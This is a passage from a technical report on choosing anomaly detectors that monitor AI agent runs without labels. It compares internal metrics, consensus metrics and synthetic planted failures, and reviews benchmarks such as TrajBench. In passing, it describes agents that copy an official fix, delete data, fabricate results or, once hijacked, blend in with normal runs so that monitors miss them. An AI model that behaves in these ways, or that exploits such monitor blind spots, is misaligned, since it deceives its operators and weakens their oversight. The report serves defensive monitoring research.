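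For agents, this assumption would mean that a failing run stands apart from other runs in whatever features the operator records. The leap-day run does, if those features include history commands. But the harmless run on an unfamiliar task also stands apart, and a run in which the agent gives up early with a polite message may not.

Repeated failures are also hard to isolate. If forty agents copy the official fix in the same way, each run has 39 close neighbours. Marques and colleagues let the analyst set a maximum clump size, which reduces the influence of neighbours that the candidate detector also flags. With a clump size of 40, forty fully flagged neighbours count as much as one normal neighbour. The operator would have to guess that size before knowing what the failures are, although the choice made little difference on most of the datasets Marques and colleagues tested.

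Measuring separability also requires every run to be a list of numbers, with meaningful distances between runs. *Towards Automated Self-Supervised Learning for Truly Unsupervised Graph Anomaly Detection* (2025) notes that IREOS is defined only for tabular data and that extending it to graphs is not trivial. A trajectory is a sequence of steps, so the operator has to summarise it as numbers first. If the candidates use different summaries, the operator has to pick one for measuring separability, which probably favours the candidates that use it.

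Marques and colleagues got good results in their own tests on 27 real datasets. For each dataset, they gave IREOS ten candidates, spread from the worst to the best by AUROC. A fast approximation of IREOS chose the best candidate on 10 datasets, compared with about three expected from random picks. But where a dataset came in several versions, they used the one whose labeled anomalies existing detectors found easiest, which makes the assumption more likely to hold.

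IREOS failed on one dataset, Wilt, where it ranked the candidates in nearly the reverse of the right order. The correlation between its ranking and the AUROC ranking was between −0.79 and −0.94, depending on the clump size. Most of the labeled anomalies in Wilt lie deep inside the densest part of the data. Agent failures could look like this too. For example, the runs of a hijacked agent that makes only routine calls might fall in the middle of the normal runs.

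Marques and colleagues also point out that a detector could get the highest possible IREOS value by giving the single most separable point a weight of 1 and every other point 0. They consider this unimportant in practice because nobody designs detectors to exploit the metric. But something similar happened by accident in their tests on the Glass dataset, where the candidate selected using IREOS gave nonzero scores to only 8 of 214 points. Its AUROC was 0.539, compared with 0.699 for the average candidate and 0.904 for the best. The eight points did look like outliers, but the candidate could not rank the other 206.

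### Do the normal runs fit in a small space?

Two other stand-alone metrics start from the normal runs, based on the idea that a good detector draws a compact region around most of the data and leaves the anomalies outside. *On Anomaly Ranking and Excess-Mass Curves* (Goix, Sabourin and Clémençon, 2015) introduced one of them, the excess-mass curve. The other, the mass-volume curve, is meant to do for unlabeled data roughly what the ROC curve does for labeled data, according to *Mass Volume Curves and Anomaly Ranking* (2017). *How to Evaluate the Quality of Unsupervised Anomaly Detection Algorithms?* (Goix, 2016) turned both curves into numbers for comparing detectors.

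Let a(x) be a candidate's anomaly score for any possible run x, observed or not. For a threshold u, the candidate's normal region is the set of all x with a(x) ≤ u. The mass-volume curve gives the volume of the smallest such region that holds at least a share α of the data:

MV(α) = min over u of Vol(a ≤ u), subject to P(a ≤ u) ≥ α.

The excess-mass curve charges a price t for each unit of volume:

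EM(t) = max over u of [P(a ≤ u) − t · Vol(a ≤ u)].

Goix uses the area under the mass-volume curve for α between 0.9 and 0.999, where a smaller area is better, and the area under the excess-mass curve for small values of t, where a larger area is better.

Suppose the only feature is a run's length, from 0 to 100 steps. To cover 95% of runs, candidate A needs a band 30 steps wide and candidate B needs one 50 steps wide, so MV(0.95) is 30 for A and 50 for B. With t = 0.01, the expression inside the excess-mass formula at 95% coverage is 0.95 − 0.01 × 30 = 0.65 for A and 0.95 − 0.01 × 50 = 0.45 for B. Both metrics favour A at this coverage, but neither depends on whether the runs outside the band are failures.

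Ranking points by the true probability density gives the best possible value on both curves, so the metrics measure how well a candidate finds the sparse regions of the data. Le Lan and Dinh's argument applies directly to these metrics, so a change in how the operator records the runs can change which candidate ranks first.

For agents, the assumption would mean that normal runs are similar enough to fit in a small part of the feature space. This is plausible for an agent that only processes refunds. But a coding agent that fixes bugs, writes documentation and occasionally migrates a database has several kinds of normal run. If migrations make up 3% of its work, a candidate detector could fit 95% of runs into a smaller region by treating every migration as an anomaly.

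The volume is also hard to compute when there are many features. The usual method is to scatter random points over the feature space and count how many land in the region, but Goix says this works only with few features. With eight or more, Goix instead draws five features at random, retrains the detector on them and computes the metric, then repeats this 50 times and averages the results. Fifty draws of five can cover at most 250 features, and an embedding of a trajectory often has more. The average also describes 50 small detectors rather than the one the operator would deploy.

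Goix tested this with three detectors (Isolation Forest, a one-class SVM and Local Outlier Factor) on 12 datasets, giving 36 pairs of detectors to compare. When the detectors were trained on normal data only, excess-mass gave the same ranking as AUROC in 28 pairs (78%) and mass-volume did in 75%, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Goix concluded that we "(almost) do not need labels" to evaluate anomaly detectors on continuous data.

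Wilt was again the worst case. Local Outlier Factor had the highest AUROC there, at 0.698, followed by Isolation Forest at 0.491 and the one-class SVM at 0.325. Excess-mass ranked them in reverse order. IREOS and excess-mass are calculated differently, but both depend on anomalies lying away from the bulk of the data, and both failed on Wilt, where the anomalies don't.

### Is there a gap between the scores?

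The simplest metrics come from clustering and use nothing but the scores. The analyst splits a candidate's scores into a top group of suspected anomalies and a bottom group containing the rest. The candidate looks good if the two groups are far apart and the scores within each group are close together. One such measure, the Xie-Beni index, is

XB = [ Σ_top (s − c_top)² + Σ_rest (s − c_rest)² ] / [ n (c_top − c_rest)² ],

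where s is a score, c_top and c_rest are the average scores of the two groups, and n is the number of runs. Lower is better.

Suppose one of five runs is a failure. Candidate A scores the four normal runs 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 and the failure 0.9, so its ranking is perfect. The bottom group's scores average 0.25, and their squared deviations sum to 0.05. The distance between the groups is 0.65, so the index is 0.05/(5 × 0.65²), or about 0.024. Candidate B gives one arbitrary run a score of 1 and the others 0. Its index is 0, the best possible value, whichever run gets the 1.

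| Candidate | Scores | Xie-Beni index | Average precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, **0.9** | 0.024 | 1 |
| B, having picked a normal run | 0, 0, 0, **0**, 1 | 0 | 0.2 to 0.5, depending on how ties are broken |

The failure's score is in bold. An operator who trusted the index would deploy candidate B. Ma and colleagues make the same point about metrics computed only from scores, by which a detector that gave each point a random 0 or 1 would appear good.

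The index can improve even when the ranking doesn't change. If candidate A cubes all its scores, they become 0.001, 0.008, 0.027, 0.064 and 0.729. Every run keeps its rank, so average precision is still 1, but the index falls from 0.024 to about 0.001. Goix required a metric to be unaffected by this kind of rescaling, as excess-mass and mass-volume are. Because the Xie-Beni index is affected, it partly measures the shape of a detector's output, and may favour detectors with long-tailed scores over those whose scores lie between fixed limits.

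For agents, the assumption would mean that failures score far above normal runs, with few runs in between. Real behaviour is probably more graded. A good monitor might give intermediate scores to runs like those in *OpenClawBench* that passed their task's check but still had an anomaly label, which would worsen the monitor's index. A monitor that outputs 1 when an agent calls one particular tool and 0 otherwise would get a perfect value if the number of runs with that call matched the size of the top group.

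The analyst also has to choose how many anomalies the clustering indices should assume. Ma and colleagues used the true number in each dataset, which an operator without labels wouldn't know.

### Do the candidates agree?

Consensus metrics assume that good candidate detectors resemble one another and bad ones are wrong in different ways. Ma and colleagues borrowed or adapted four such metrics from other fields. All four start from each candidate's ranking of the runs.

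The first is UDR, or unsupervised disentanglement ranking, which researchers developed for choosing among neural networks that learn representations. The original idea was that a network with good settings gives similar results each time it is retrained from a different random start. Ma and colleagues apply UDR to anomaly detection by judging the detector and varying its hyperparameters instead of the random start. They measure how similarly two candidates rank the same runs, for example with a rank correlation. A candidate's value is its median similarity to other candidates that use the same detector with different settings.

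They doubt the assumption themselves, because most detectors are sensitive to their settings, which is one reason model selection is needed. The best HDBSCAN setting in Zhong and colleagues' tests also varied widely between sets of agent logs, so a useful setting may be one that disagrees with most of the others. A detector can also be stable without being accurate. If run length dominates the features, a detector may rank runs by length under every setting and so get a high UDR value, even on the retail tasks where ranking by length did slightly worse than guessing.

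Model centrality compares each candidate with the whole pool, including other types of detector. With N candidates, the value for candidate i is

MCᵢ = (1/(N − 1)) Σ_{k≠i} sim(i, k),

and the operator picks the candidate with the highest average similarity to the others. This works if errors are independent. It fails if many candidates share the same error.

Suppose an operator has five candidate detectors for finding copied fixes. Four are neighbour-based detectors with slightly different settings, all using counts of steps and edits. The fifth also uses the count of history commands, and it is the only one that ranks the copied fix first. The first four have a similarity of 0.9 to one another and 0.2 to the fifth. Each of them therefore has an average similarity to the other detectors of (3 × 0.9 + 0.2)/4 = 0.725, while the fifth averages 0.2 and ranks last. The result would be reversed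 if the operator had tried four settings of the fifth detector and one of the others, because the ranking depends on how many variants of each idea are included.

The other two consensus metrics try to work out which candidates deserve more trust. HITS, originally an algorithm for ranking web pages, gives each candidate a trust value h and each run an anomaly value a. If candidate i puts run j at rank rᵢⱼ, the two values depend on each other:

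hᵢ ∝ Σⱼ aⱼ / rᵢⱼ and aⱼ ∝ Σᵢ hᵢ / rᵢⱼ.

The algorithm starts by giving every candidate detector the same trust score. It then raises a run's anomaly score if trusted detectors rank the run near the top, and raises a detector's trust score if it ranks anomalous runs near the top. It repeats these updates until both sets of scores settle.

Repeating the calculation lowers the fifth detector's trust further. Suppose the four near-copies rank a harmless run first and the copied fix fifth, while the fifth detector does the reverse. If we ignore the other runs for simplicity, the fifth detector has 58% as much trust as each of the others after one round, and 48% once the values settle. The first round makes the harmless run look more anomalous, which lowers the fifth detector's trust, and that makes the harmless run look even more anomalous.

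The last metric builds pseudo-labels from an ensemble. It averages all the candidates' rankings to get a consensus, then adds candidates to a group in order of their agreement with it. A candidate stays only if the enlarged group still matches the consensus well enough. The group's combined ranking then becomes the new consensus, and each candidate's final value is its rank correlation with that ranking. In the example, the four near-copies dominate the average from the start.

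Marques and colleagues object more generally to treating an ensemble as the truth. An operator who trusts the ensemble enough to judge other detectors by it could deploy the ensemble itself, and otherwise the ensemble is one more candidate that needs evaluating. Ma and colleagues found that using the combined ranking from HITS or from the pseudo-label method gave no significant advantage over picking a single candidate.

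For agents, the assumption that detectors err independently looks doubtful when most candidates read the same features. Naagarajan and Streif's text and activation detectors each caught failures that the other missed. In a pool of twenty text detectors and one activation detector, a consensus metric would probably choose a text detector, and the operator would miss the failures that only activations revealed. An operator could limit this bias by including equal numbers of candidates from each feature set.

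### A test with 297 candidates

The three stand-alone approaches came with small tests on different data, none of which compared the approaches with each other. Ma and colleagues were the first to compare all three, along with the four consensus metrics. They built 297 candidates from eight detectors by varying each detector's settings. These included 81 versions of Isolation Forest and 36 each of Local Outlier Factor, k nearest neighbours and the one-class SVM. The 39 tabular datasets had 129 to 49,534 points each, of which 0.2% to 46% were anomalies.

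Ma and colleagues used each metric to choose one candidate per dataset without labels. They then used the labels to compute the average precision of that choice and compared it with two baselines. The first, random choice, is the average over all 297 candidates. The second is the average over the 81 Isolation Forests, which is what an operator could expect from always using that detector with random settings.

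They tested for significance with a one-sided Wilcoxon signed-rank test. It ranks the differences between two methods by size across the 39 datasets and checks whether those in favour of the first method outweigh those against it. A p-value of 0.05 or less counts as a significant advantage for the first method, and 0.95 or more as a significant disadvantage. They also looked for the smallest q at which the q-th best candidate on each dataset was no longer significantly better than the metric's choice.

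| Method | Mean AP | p, better than random | p, better than Isolation Forest | Comparable to the q-th best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xie-Beni | 0.354 | 0.500 | 0.981 | 127 |
| Excess-mass | 0.322 | 0.539 | 0.979 | 115 |
| IREOS | 0.335 | 0.303 | 0.908 | 99 |
| UDR | 0.384 | 0.004 | 0.825 | 93 |
| Model centrality | 0.404 | <0.001 | 0.182 | 82 |
| HITS | 0.397 | <0.001 | 0.494 | 95 |
| Ensemble pseudo-labels | 0.371 | 0.002 | 0.730 | 81 |
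| Random choice | 0.342 | – | 1.000 | 144 |
| Isolation Forest, random settings | 0.399 | – | – | 84 |

For UDR and model centrality, the table gives the version whose similarity measure puts most weight on the top of the ranking.

No stand-alone metric did significantly better than choosing a detector at random. That includes Xie-Beni, which was among the best of the ten clustering indices in the study, and mass-volume (p = 0.687). Two of the other clustering indices were significantly worse than random. All the consensus metrics beat random choice, but none significantly beat an Isolation Forest with random settings. Model centrality had a slightly higher mean AP than the Isolation Forest (0.404 against 0.399), but the difference could easily be chance.

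The result for stand-alone metrics depends somewhat on the measure. When *A Large-scale Study on Unsupervised Outlier Model Selection* uses AUROC, IREOS beats random choice (0.730 against 0.704, p = 0.006) and model centrality beats Isolation Forest (0.771 against 0.763, p = 0.034). These metrics therefore contain some information about quality, but the gains are too small to matter much, and an operator who can review only the top few runs should care more about AP.

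Excess-mass agreed with AUROC in nearly four pairs out of five but did badly here, probably in part because the pool was larger. A metric that ranks most pairs correctly will often find the best of three candidates, but among 297, the candidate with the highest value is likely to be one whose quality the metric overestimates. One such candidate, like B in the Xie-Beni example, is enough to cause a wrong selection, however well the metric ranks the other 296.

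The consensus results may also be partly due to the mix of detectors in the pool. Isolation Forest was the strongest detector on average and supplied more than a quarter of the candidates. A metric that picks the most typical candidate could do well simply because the best detector was also the most common. Ma and colleagues did not vary the mix, so their results can't show how large this effect was.

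On the largest dataset, IREOS took more than 16 days to run because it trains a classifier for every point. Model centrality, which compares every pair of candidates, took less than an hour. HITS, the pseudo-label method and a version of model centrality that compares each candidate with only about 18 others all finished within ten minutes. On a dataset of about 7,000 points, Marques and colleagues' shortcuts for IREOS cut the computation for one candidate from about 98 days on a single processor core to four minutes.

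These times are in addition to the time needed to train the whole pool. Ma and colleagues conclude that none of the metrics would be useful in practice, since an operator would train 297 candidates and get about the same result as from one Isolation Forest, which is very fast to train. The extra computation is probably a weaker objection for agents, because running a language model usually takes far more computation than fitting small detectors to its logs. But the lack of any gain in accuracy is a problem regardless of how much computation the metrics require.

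Isolation Forest was a modest baseline. It was comparable to the 84th best candidate per dataset, and on 28 of the 39 datasets some other type of detector had a higher average AP. On the vowels dataset, the Isolation Forests averaged an AP of 0.134, compared with 0.690 for an angle-based detector. Choosing well could therefore have improved AP a lot, but choosing by internal metrics did not achieve that gain.

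Isolation Forest is not a safe default for agents either. Ma and colleagues used it as their strongest baseline because it had the best average on their labeled tables. On agent steps in *MAADBench*, both one-class detectors beat it, and in Advani's tests it did worse than flagging every run. If most detectors in an operator's pool are weak, a consensus metric may just rank the most typical weak one highest.

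### Later tests and narrow exceptions

Ma and colleagues' study is now a historical baseline, but newer tests on time series have not overturned it. *RAMSeS* (2026) reports that TSB-AutoAD, a 2025 benchmark of automated selection methods, found strong variability across domains. In *Retrieval Over Training* (Panourgias, Stanzione and colleagues, 2026), the best unsupervised selector, which relies on synthetic anomalies, reached a VUS-PR of 0.40, compared with 0.74 for a method that uses labeled past series.

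Some narrower studies are more encouraging. *Can We Predict kNN-Based Anomalous Sound Detection Performance from Embedding-Space Geometry?* (2026) examines detectors that identify faulty machines by sound. Choosing a detector using only the variance of its scores on normal recordings beat random choice by 2.4 percentage points. A fixed choice based on labeled anomalies from related machines gained 3.6 points, so variance alone achieved about two-thirds of that gain. The variance method relies on an idea similar to the compactness assumption that did so poorly in Ma and colleagues' tests.

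In particle physics, *How to pick the best anomaly detector?* (Hein, Kasieczka and colleagues, 2025) proposes ARGOS, a label-free metric for detectors built on weakly supervised classifiers, which learn from noisy or indirect labels. Choosing settings, architectures and features by ARGOS worked better than choosing them by the classifiers' training loss. For medical images, *AUCp* (2026) reports that, across four detection methods and seven datasets, an approximate AUROC computed on unlabeled validation data was a more reliable guide than reconstruction error.

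Each of these studies covers one family of detectors on one kind of data, and the sound detectors also had recordings known to be normal. Choosing a detector under those conditions is much easier than choosing among eight unrelated detectors on 39 unrelated tables. For agents, this suggests that an internal metric is more likely to help choose the settings of one detector, with fixed features and a reference set of known successes, than to help choose among all 24 monitors. None of these studies tested this on agent trajectories.

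Operators with a handful of confirmed failures could also use IREOS to test the assumption itself. Marques and colleagues do this with public datasets. They treat the true labels as if a detector had produced them, compute the IREOS value I, and adjust it for chance:

I_adj = (I − E[I]) / (1 − E[I]),

where E[I] is the value expected from random labels. A result near 1 means that the labeled anomalies are easy to separate, and a result near 0 means that they are no easier to separate than randomly chosen points. Five failures are too few to rank 24 monitors, but they might be enough to rule out a feature set. If five copied fixes scored near 0 on step and edit counts, for example, the operator would have good reason to record something else before computing any metric that depends on separability.

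## Testing detectors on synthetic anomalies

Synthetic anomalies, unlike internal metrics, let the hosting company and the benchmark maintainer each specify what counts as a failure. The company adds loops to some good runs. The maintainer takes the same runs and replaces the agent's own fix with a copied one. Both know which runs they altered, so they have labels without reviewing any runs. Each then deploys the candidate detector that best separates the altered runs from the untouched ones. Whether that is the right detector depends on how closely the planted failures resemble real ones.

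### From good runs to a chosen candidate

*Model Selection of Anomaly Detectors in the Absence of Labeled Validation Data* (Fung, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) describes the procedure for images. The procedure has four steps when applied to trajectories.

1. Collect runs that are presumably normal and split them at random into two groups.
2. Alter every run in one group, for example by changing a tool call or inserting a detour.
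3. Mix the altered runs with the untouched group, and label the altered ones as failures.
4. Score the mixture with every candidate, compute each candidate's AUROC or AP, and pick the candidate with the highest value.

Choosing a detector by testing it on synthetic failures assumes that the candidates would rank in the same order on real ones. The synthetic failures can be much easier to catch, as long as the ranking stays the same. Fung and colleagues looked for a mathematical guarantee of this, based on how much the synthetic test set differs from a real one, and found no tight bound.

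Goswami, Challu and colleagues (2022), in *Unsupervised Model Selection for Time-series Anomaly Detection*, give two reasons why testing on planted anomalies can fail. Real anomalies may differ in type from the planted ones. The supposedly normal data may also contain real anomalies, and the test then penalises any detector that flags them. *A Domain Knowledge Informed Approach for Anomaly Detection* (2025), on sounds inside electric vehicles, also warns that real anomalies may differ from the planted ones.

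The ranking of detectors can reverse between planted and real failures, as in this small example. Three candidate detectors combine the same step scores differently. One takes the highest score in the run, one averages the two highest, and one averages all of them. The operator plants a failure by altering a single step of an uneventful run. In the real failure, every step is moderately unusual.

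| Run | Step scores | Highest | Average of top two | Average of all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 5, 2, 1, 0 | 5 | 3.5 | 2 |
| Normal | 4, 3, 1, 0 | 4 | 3.5 | 2 |
| Normal | 4, 1, 1, 1 | 4 | 2.5 | 1.75 |
| Normal | 2, 1, 1, 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.25 |
| Planted failure | 0, 6, 0, 0 | 6 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Real failure | 3, 3, 3, 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| **AUROC, planted failure** | | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| **AUROC, real failure** | | 0.25 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

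The operator would deploy the candidate that uses the highest step score, and that candidate would then rank the real failure below three of the four normal runs.

Mistakes in real runs tend to spread. Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, studied 2,518 agent runs and found that a wrong step makes the next one 11 to 14 times more likely to be wrong. If an operator splices a bad step into a good run and leaves the later steps unchanged, the planted mistake doesn't spread.

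Advani tuned Trajectory Guard on anomalies made by splicing, and its results partly reversed on real agent failures. The table shows the share of failures each method caught.

| Method | Planted failures | RAS-Eval attacks | Who&When failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Flash 1.5 as judge | 0.98 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| GPT-4o Mini as judge | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.79 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 as judge | 0.94 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
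| Trajectory Guard | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| Phi-3-mini as judge | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.88 |

On RAS-Eval, nine of the ten pairs of methods kept the order they had on planted failures. On Who&When, GPT-4o Mini fell from second place to last. A partly wrong ranking can still lead to a good choice, since an operator who picked the top method on planted failures would have chosen Gemini, which did well on both real collections. However, neither real collection contains normal runs, so these figures don't measure false alarms.

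### How TrajBench makes agent failures

Liu and colleagues let a planted error affect the rest of the run. Their dataset, TrajBench (February 2026), starts from expert runs in the AgentBank collection. Its 13 tasks cover reasoning, mathematics, programming, web navigation and embodied AI, in which an agent acts in a physical or simulated environment. A validator model checked the reasoning in 37,625 runs and kept 34,436 of them.

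For each remaining run, the pipeline picks a step, preferably in the middle, and inserts an error there. A strong language model then writes the rest of the run so that it follows from the error. Because the pipeline chose the step, it can label the run as anomalous and record where the error begins without a human annotator. It inserts three types of anomaly in roughly equal numbers.

| Type | What the pipeline does |
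|---|---|
| Task failure | Replaces sound reasoning with a flawed version, or changes an action to use the wrong tool or invalid parameters |
| Process inefficiency | Inserts a loop or detour that doesn't affect the outcome |
| Unwarranted continuation | Makes the task impossible, so that the agent invents a plan when it should refuse, or signals that the task is complete and has the agent carry on |

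Liu and colleagues derived 31,742 anomalous runs from normal ones and paired each with its original, for a total of 63,484 runs. People then reviewed 500 samples, 100 from each domain, and agreed with the automatic label on the type of anomaly in 96.2% of cases and on its location in 94.5%.

These rates show that the labels describe the planted errors accurately, but the reviewers did not assess whether a working agent would make the same errors. The three types also leave out some important failures. The leap-day run from the start of this report fits none of them, because it completes its task, wastes no steps and stops when it is done. The benchmark maintainer would have to add a fourth type for copied fixes.

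Writing style may also make the planted failures too easy to detect. The normal runs come from AgentBank, while another language model writes the end of each anomalous run. A detector could score well by recognising the change in style. To check for this, an operator could have the same model rewrite the ends of some normal runs without planting an error. A good detector should not flag these rewritten runs.

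### What TrajAD learned from planted errors

Liu and colleagues used TrajBench to train a detector, not to choose among several. The detector, TrajAD, is a fine-tuned version of Qwen3-4B, a language model with 4 billion parameters. It classifies a run as normal or anomalous and identifies the first wrong step.

On new runs of familiar tasks, TrajAD had a macro-F1 of 0.818 (the average of the F1 scores for normal and anomalous runs), compared with 0.704 for Qwen3-4B without the fine-tuning. The difference was larger for locating errors, where TrajAD was right 53.8% of the time and none of the four untrained models exceeded 9.1%.

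A model's answer counted as correct only if it named the right step and described the error in words similar to the reference description. Liu and colleagues added the second requirement because models could score about 71.5% on step numbers alone, often without identifying the error. This suggests that the position of a planted error is partly predictable, perhaps because the pipeline favours steps in the middle.

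They also trained a version without any embodied-AI runs and tested it only on that domain.

| Model, tested on embodied AI | Macro-F1 | Errors located |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B without fine-tuning | 0.709 | 11.5% |
| TrajAD trained on the other four domains | 0.831 | 38.3% |
| TrajAD trained on all five domains | 0.838 | 52.5% |

TrajAD's ability to detect errors transferred almost completely to the new domain, but its ability to locate them transferred only partly. However, the same pipeline planted the errors in all five domains, so the new tasks contained types of error that TrajAD had already seen in training. Liu and colleagues did not test it on a type of anomaly left out of training or on naturally occurring failures. Those tests would be more informative for an operator worried about misbehaviour that nobody has described.

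### Choosing detectors for faulty machines

The most direct test of selection uses recordings of industrial machines. In *Can We Predict kNN-Based Anomalous Sound Detection Performance from Embedding-Space Geometry?* (September 2026), Kevin Wilkinghoff and Zheng-Hua Tan chose among 208 candidate detectors on 174 tasks. Each task has 1,000 recordings of a machine running normally, and a labeled test set for checking the choice afterwards. Every candidate turns a recording into an embedding and scores it by its distance from the nearest normal recording. The candidates differ in which of four audio models they use and in how they summarise a recording as one embedding, much as trajectory monitors differ in how they combine steps.

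The measure of success is regret, the AUROC of the best candidate minus that of the chosen one. Random choice had an average regret of 7.93 percentage points. Choosing by the variance of normal scores reduced this by 2.40 points, and a fixed choice based on labeled anomalies from related machines reduced it by 3.58. The 3.58-point average includes the machines that supplied the labels. On the other machines, the reduction was about 3.4 points.

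Wilkinghoff and Tan then made pseudo-anomalies, which are synthetic anomalies created as embeddings instead of as audio. The obvious way to use them is to compute each candidate's AUROC against them, but many candidates separate them perfectly and tie at 1. Wilkinghoff and Tan got better results from a formula that also takes account of the size of the gap:

AUROC ≥ μ² / (V_normal + V_pseudo + μ²),

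where μ is the average score of the pseudo-anomalies minus that of the normal recordings, and the two V terms are the variances of those scores. If two candidates both separate the groups perfectly and all the variances are 0.5, a gap of 3 gives 9/10 = 0.90 and a gap of 2 gives 4/5 = 0.80, so the formula breaks the tie. The inequality holds only for the pseudo-anomalies, so it guarantees nothing about real faults.

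The next table gives the regret on the evaluation sets. The fixed choice was made without labels from the machines in these sets. The last column covers detectors that adjust each distance for how crowded the surrounding region is.

| Basis for the choice | Metadata or labels needed | Regret | Regret with adjusted distances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal recordings from other operating conditions | Operating condition | 3.29 | 3.75 |
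| A mixture of shuffled features and all three kinds of real recording | All three kinds of metadata | 3.78 | 4.48 |
| Normal recordings of other machine types | Machine type | 4.14 | 5.60 |
| Normal recordings from another recording domain | Domain | 4.42 | 7.02 |
| Fixed choice, no pseudo-anomalies | Labeled anomalies from related machines | 4.51 | 4.76 |
| Draws from a bell curve fitted to normal embeddings | None | 4.73 | 4.95 |
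| Shuffled features | None | 5.17 | 3.67 |
| Variance of normal scores, no pseudo-anomalies | None | 5.30 | 5.19 |
| Pure random noise | None | 5.42 | 5.48 |
| Random choice | None | 7.99 | 8.01 |
| Elements swapped between recordings | None | 8.38 | 7.99 |
| Pieces of different recordings joined together | None | 9.03 | 7.41 |

The most reliable pseudo-anomalies were real recordings of normal operation under other conditions. An agent operator could do something similar using good runs of a different task. For example, they could test whether a candidate monitor flags a refund run among address-change runs. This requires a record of each run's task, which many operators probably have.

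Shuffling features requires no metadata. Each number in the pseudo-anomaly comes from a different, randomly chosen normal recording, so every value is ordinary but the combination may not be. For agents, this could produce a long run with no edits. With plain distances, shuffling did worse than the fixed choice and about as well as variance alone. With adjusted distances, it beat the fixed choice by 1.09 points (95% confidence interval 0.05 to 2.09), and Wilkinghoff and Tan recommend it as the default. They did so after comparing many constructions on labeled tests, so an operator who adopts it should expect a gain somewhat smaller than 3.67.

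Some pseudo-anomalies failed because they were too easy to detect. Candidates separated pure noise perfectly from normal recordings in at least 96% of cases, so there was little basis for choosing between them. Fung and colleagues had the same problem when they used unrelated photographs as synthetic anomalies. Most candidates had an AUROC close to 1, and the correlation between these scores and the candidates' real ranking was close to zero.

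Other pseudo-anomalies were too hard to tell from normal data. With adjusted distances, pseudo-anomalies made by joining pieces of several recordings scored no higher on average than normal recordings in about 30% of cases. Summarising the pieces as one embedding probably smooths out what was unusual about the mixture. Swapping steps between agent runs could fail in the same way if the monitor averages step embeddings.

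### When the same generator writes the test

Wilkinghoff and Tan could check their choices against real faults. An operator without confirmed failures may have only synthetic ones, and may use the same generator to tune a monitor and to test it. The test then measures only how well the monitor catches that generator's failures. Advani acknowledges that relying on anomalies made by GPT-5 "risks circularity".

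The verifier of agent runs in *EnterpriseSynth* (2026) initially caught 57% to 80% of planted errors. The misses revealed gaps in the verifier, and after repairs it caught 98% of the errors in a set of 44 corrupted runs. The planted errors were a good way to find bugs, but the 98% is not an estimate of how many unplanned errors the verifier would catch.

A public benchmark can also make these tests circular. Goswami and colleagues found that testing time-series detectors on planted noise often led to a good choice of detector. They suggest this may be partly because the benchmark's creators had added noise and distortion to 100 of its 250 datasets.

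One remedy is to choose the monitor with one generator and test it with another. The two generators should use different definitions of failure, since a new language model with the same instructions may produce much the same errors. Advani prompts for steps that fit the domain and look valid but make no sense in the sequence. *Think Twice, Act Once* (2026), which is on embodied agents, instead prompts for mistakes that an agent is likely to make, such as completing only part of an instruction or confusing two similar objects. Its prompt also requires the agent to be unaware of the mistake, so that its written reasoning doesn't reveal the error.

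Averaging the detector rankings from several anomaly generators is not always better than using one generator. Goswami and colleagues combined the rankings from five kinds of planted anomaly, and the combined rankings significantly beat random choice on four to seven of ten datasets, depending on how they were combined. Two of the five kinds, used alone, did so on eight. An operator wouldn't know in advance which kinds would work best, but disagreement between the rankings would at least show that the choice of detector depends on the type of failure.

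Holding out a type of anomaly tests this more directly. With TrajBench, an operator could choose a candidate using task failures and inefficiency, test it on unwarranted continuation, and then repeat with each of the other types held out. A candidate that performs best all three times is a safer choice than one that performs best only on the types used to select it. Because the same pipeline and completion model produced all three types, this works best alongside a second generator.

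Real incidents provide the strongest check. An operator with a few confirmed failures can restart the agent several times from just before each mistake and keep the runs in which the mistake recurs. These runs add test cases with the agent's own wording and behaviour, but they still represent only a few distinct incidents, so they are better for rejecting a monitor that misses them than for ranking 24 monitors.

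Operators with no incidents can use public collections of real failures. Rahman and colleagues released TRAVERSE, a benchmark of 1,423 runs that includes both successful runs and naturally occurring failures. People labeled each step as correct or incorrect and marked the first mistake in every failed run. Because it includes successful runs, operators can use it to measure false alarms, which they can't do with RAS-Eval or Who&When. But its runs come from public coding and computer-use tasks, so an operator's own failures may look different.

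Rahman and colleagues' results can also help an operator write better synthetic failures. The researchers sorted 6,967 mistakes into 78 types and found that invalid actions were the most common, but mostly followed from earlier errors in reasoning or planning. An operator who plants only invalid tool calls would therefore leave out the errors that usually lead to them. Some runs that passed their task's check had also deleted data or fabricated a result, so passing runs need some review before they are used as the normal examples in a test.

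### Why sound worked and mixed time series did poorly

In *TSB-AutoAD*, Liu, Lee and Paparrizos (2025) tested ways to select a detector on 308 time series from nine domains, including medicine, finance and web services. Planting anomalies was the best way to select one without labels, but only four of the twelve variants they tried ranked above random choice, and the best variant beat a random pick on 170 of the 308 series.

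The normal data explain part of the difference from the sound study. Wilkinghoff and Tan had 1,000 recordings known to be normal for each task. The time series already contained real anomalies, which the test labeled as normal. Some variants avoid this by building an artificial series from the seasonal pattern and random noise, then planting anomalies in it. This helped some tests but not all. The test with planted spikes rose from 41st to 26th place among all the methods in *TSB-AutoAD*, while the test with planted changes of speed slipped from 22nd to 23rd.

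The pools of candidates also differed. The candidates for sound data all used nearest-neighbour distances, while the time-series pools contained 23 or 32 detectors based on many different ideas. Synthetic selection improved when Liu, Lee and Paparrizos cut the pool to ten strong detectors. Goswami and colleagues, who got better results on time series, also used a smaller pool, with 19 candidates based on five detectors. They also chose one candidate for a whole group of related series, so an unlucky result on a single series mattered less.

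But clean data and a uniform pool were not enough for the sound study to succeed. With the same recordings and candidates, regret ranged from 3.29 to 9.03 depending on how the planted anomalies were constructed, and some constructions did worse than random choice. How well the planted anomalies matched the real ones probably mattered at least as much as the data and the pool. For example, Goswami and colleagues found that planted changes of speed worked well on breathing data, probably because slowed breathing is a common real anomaly.

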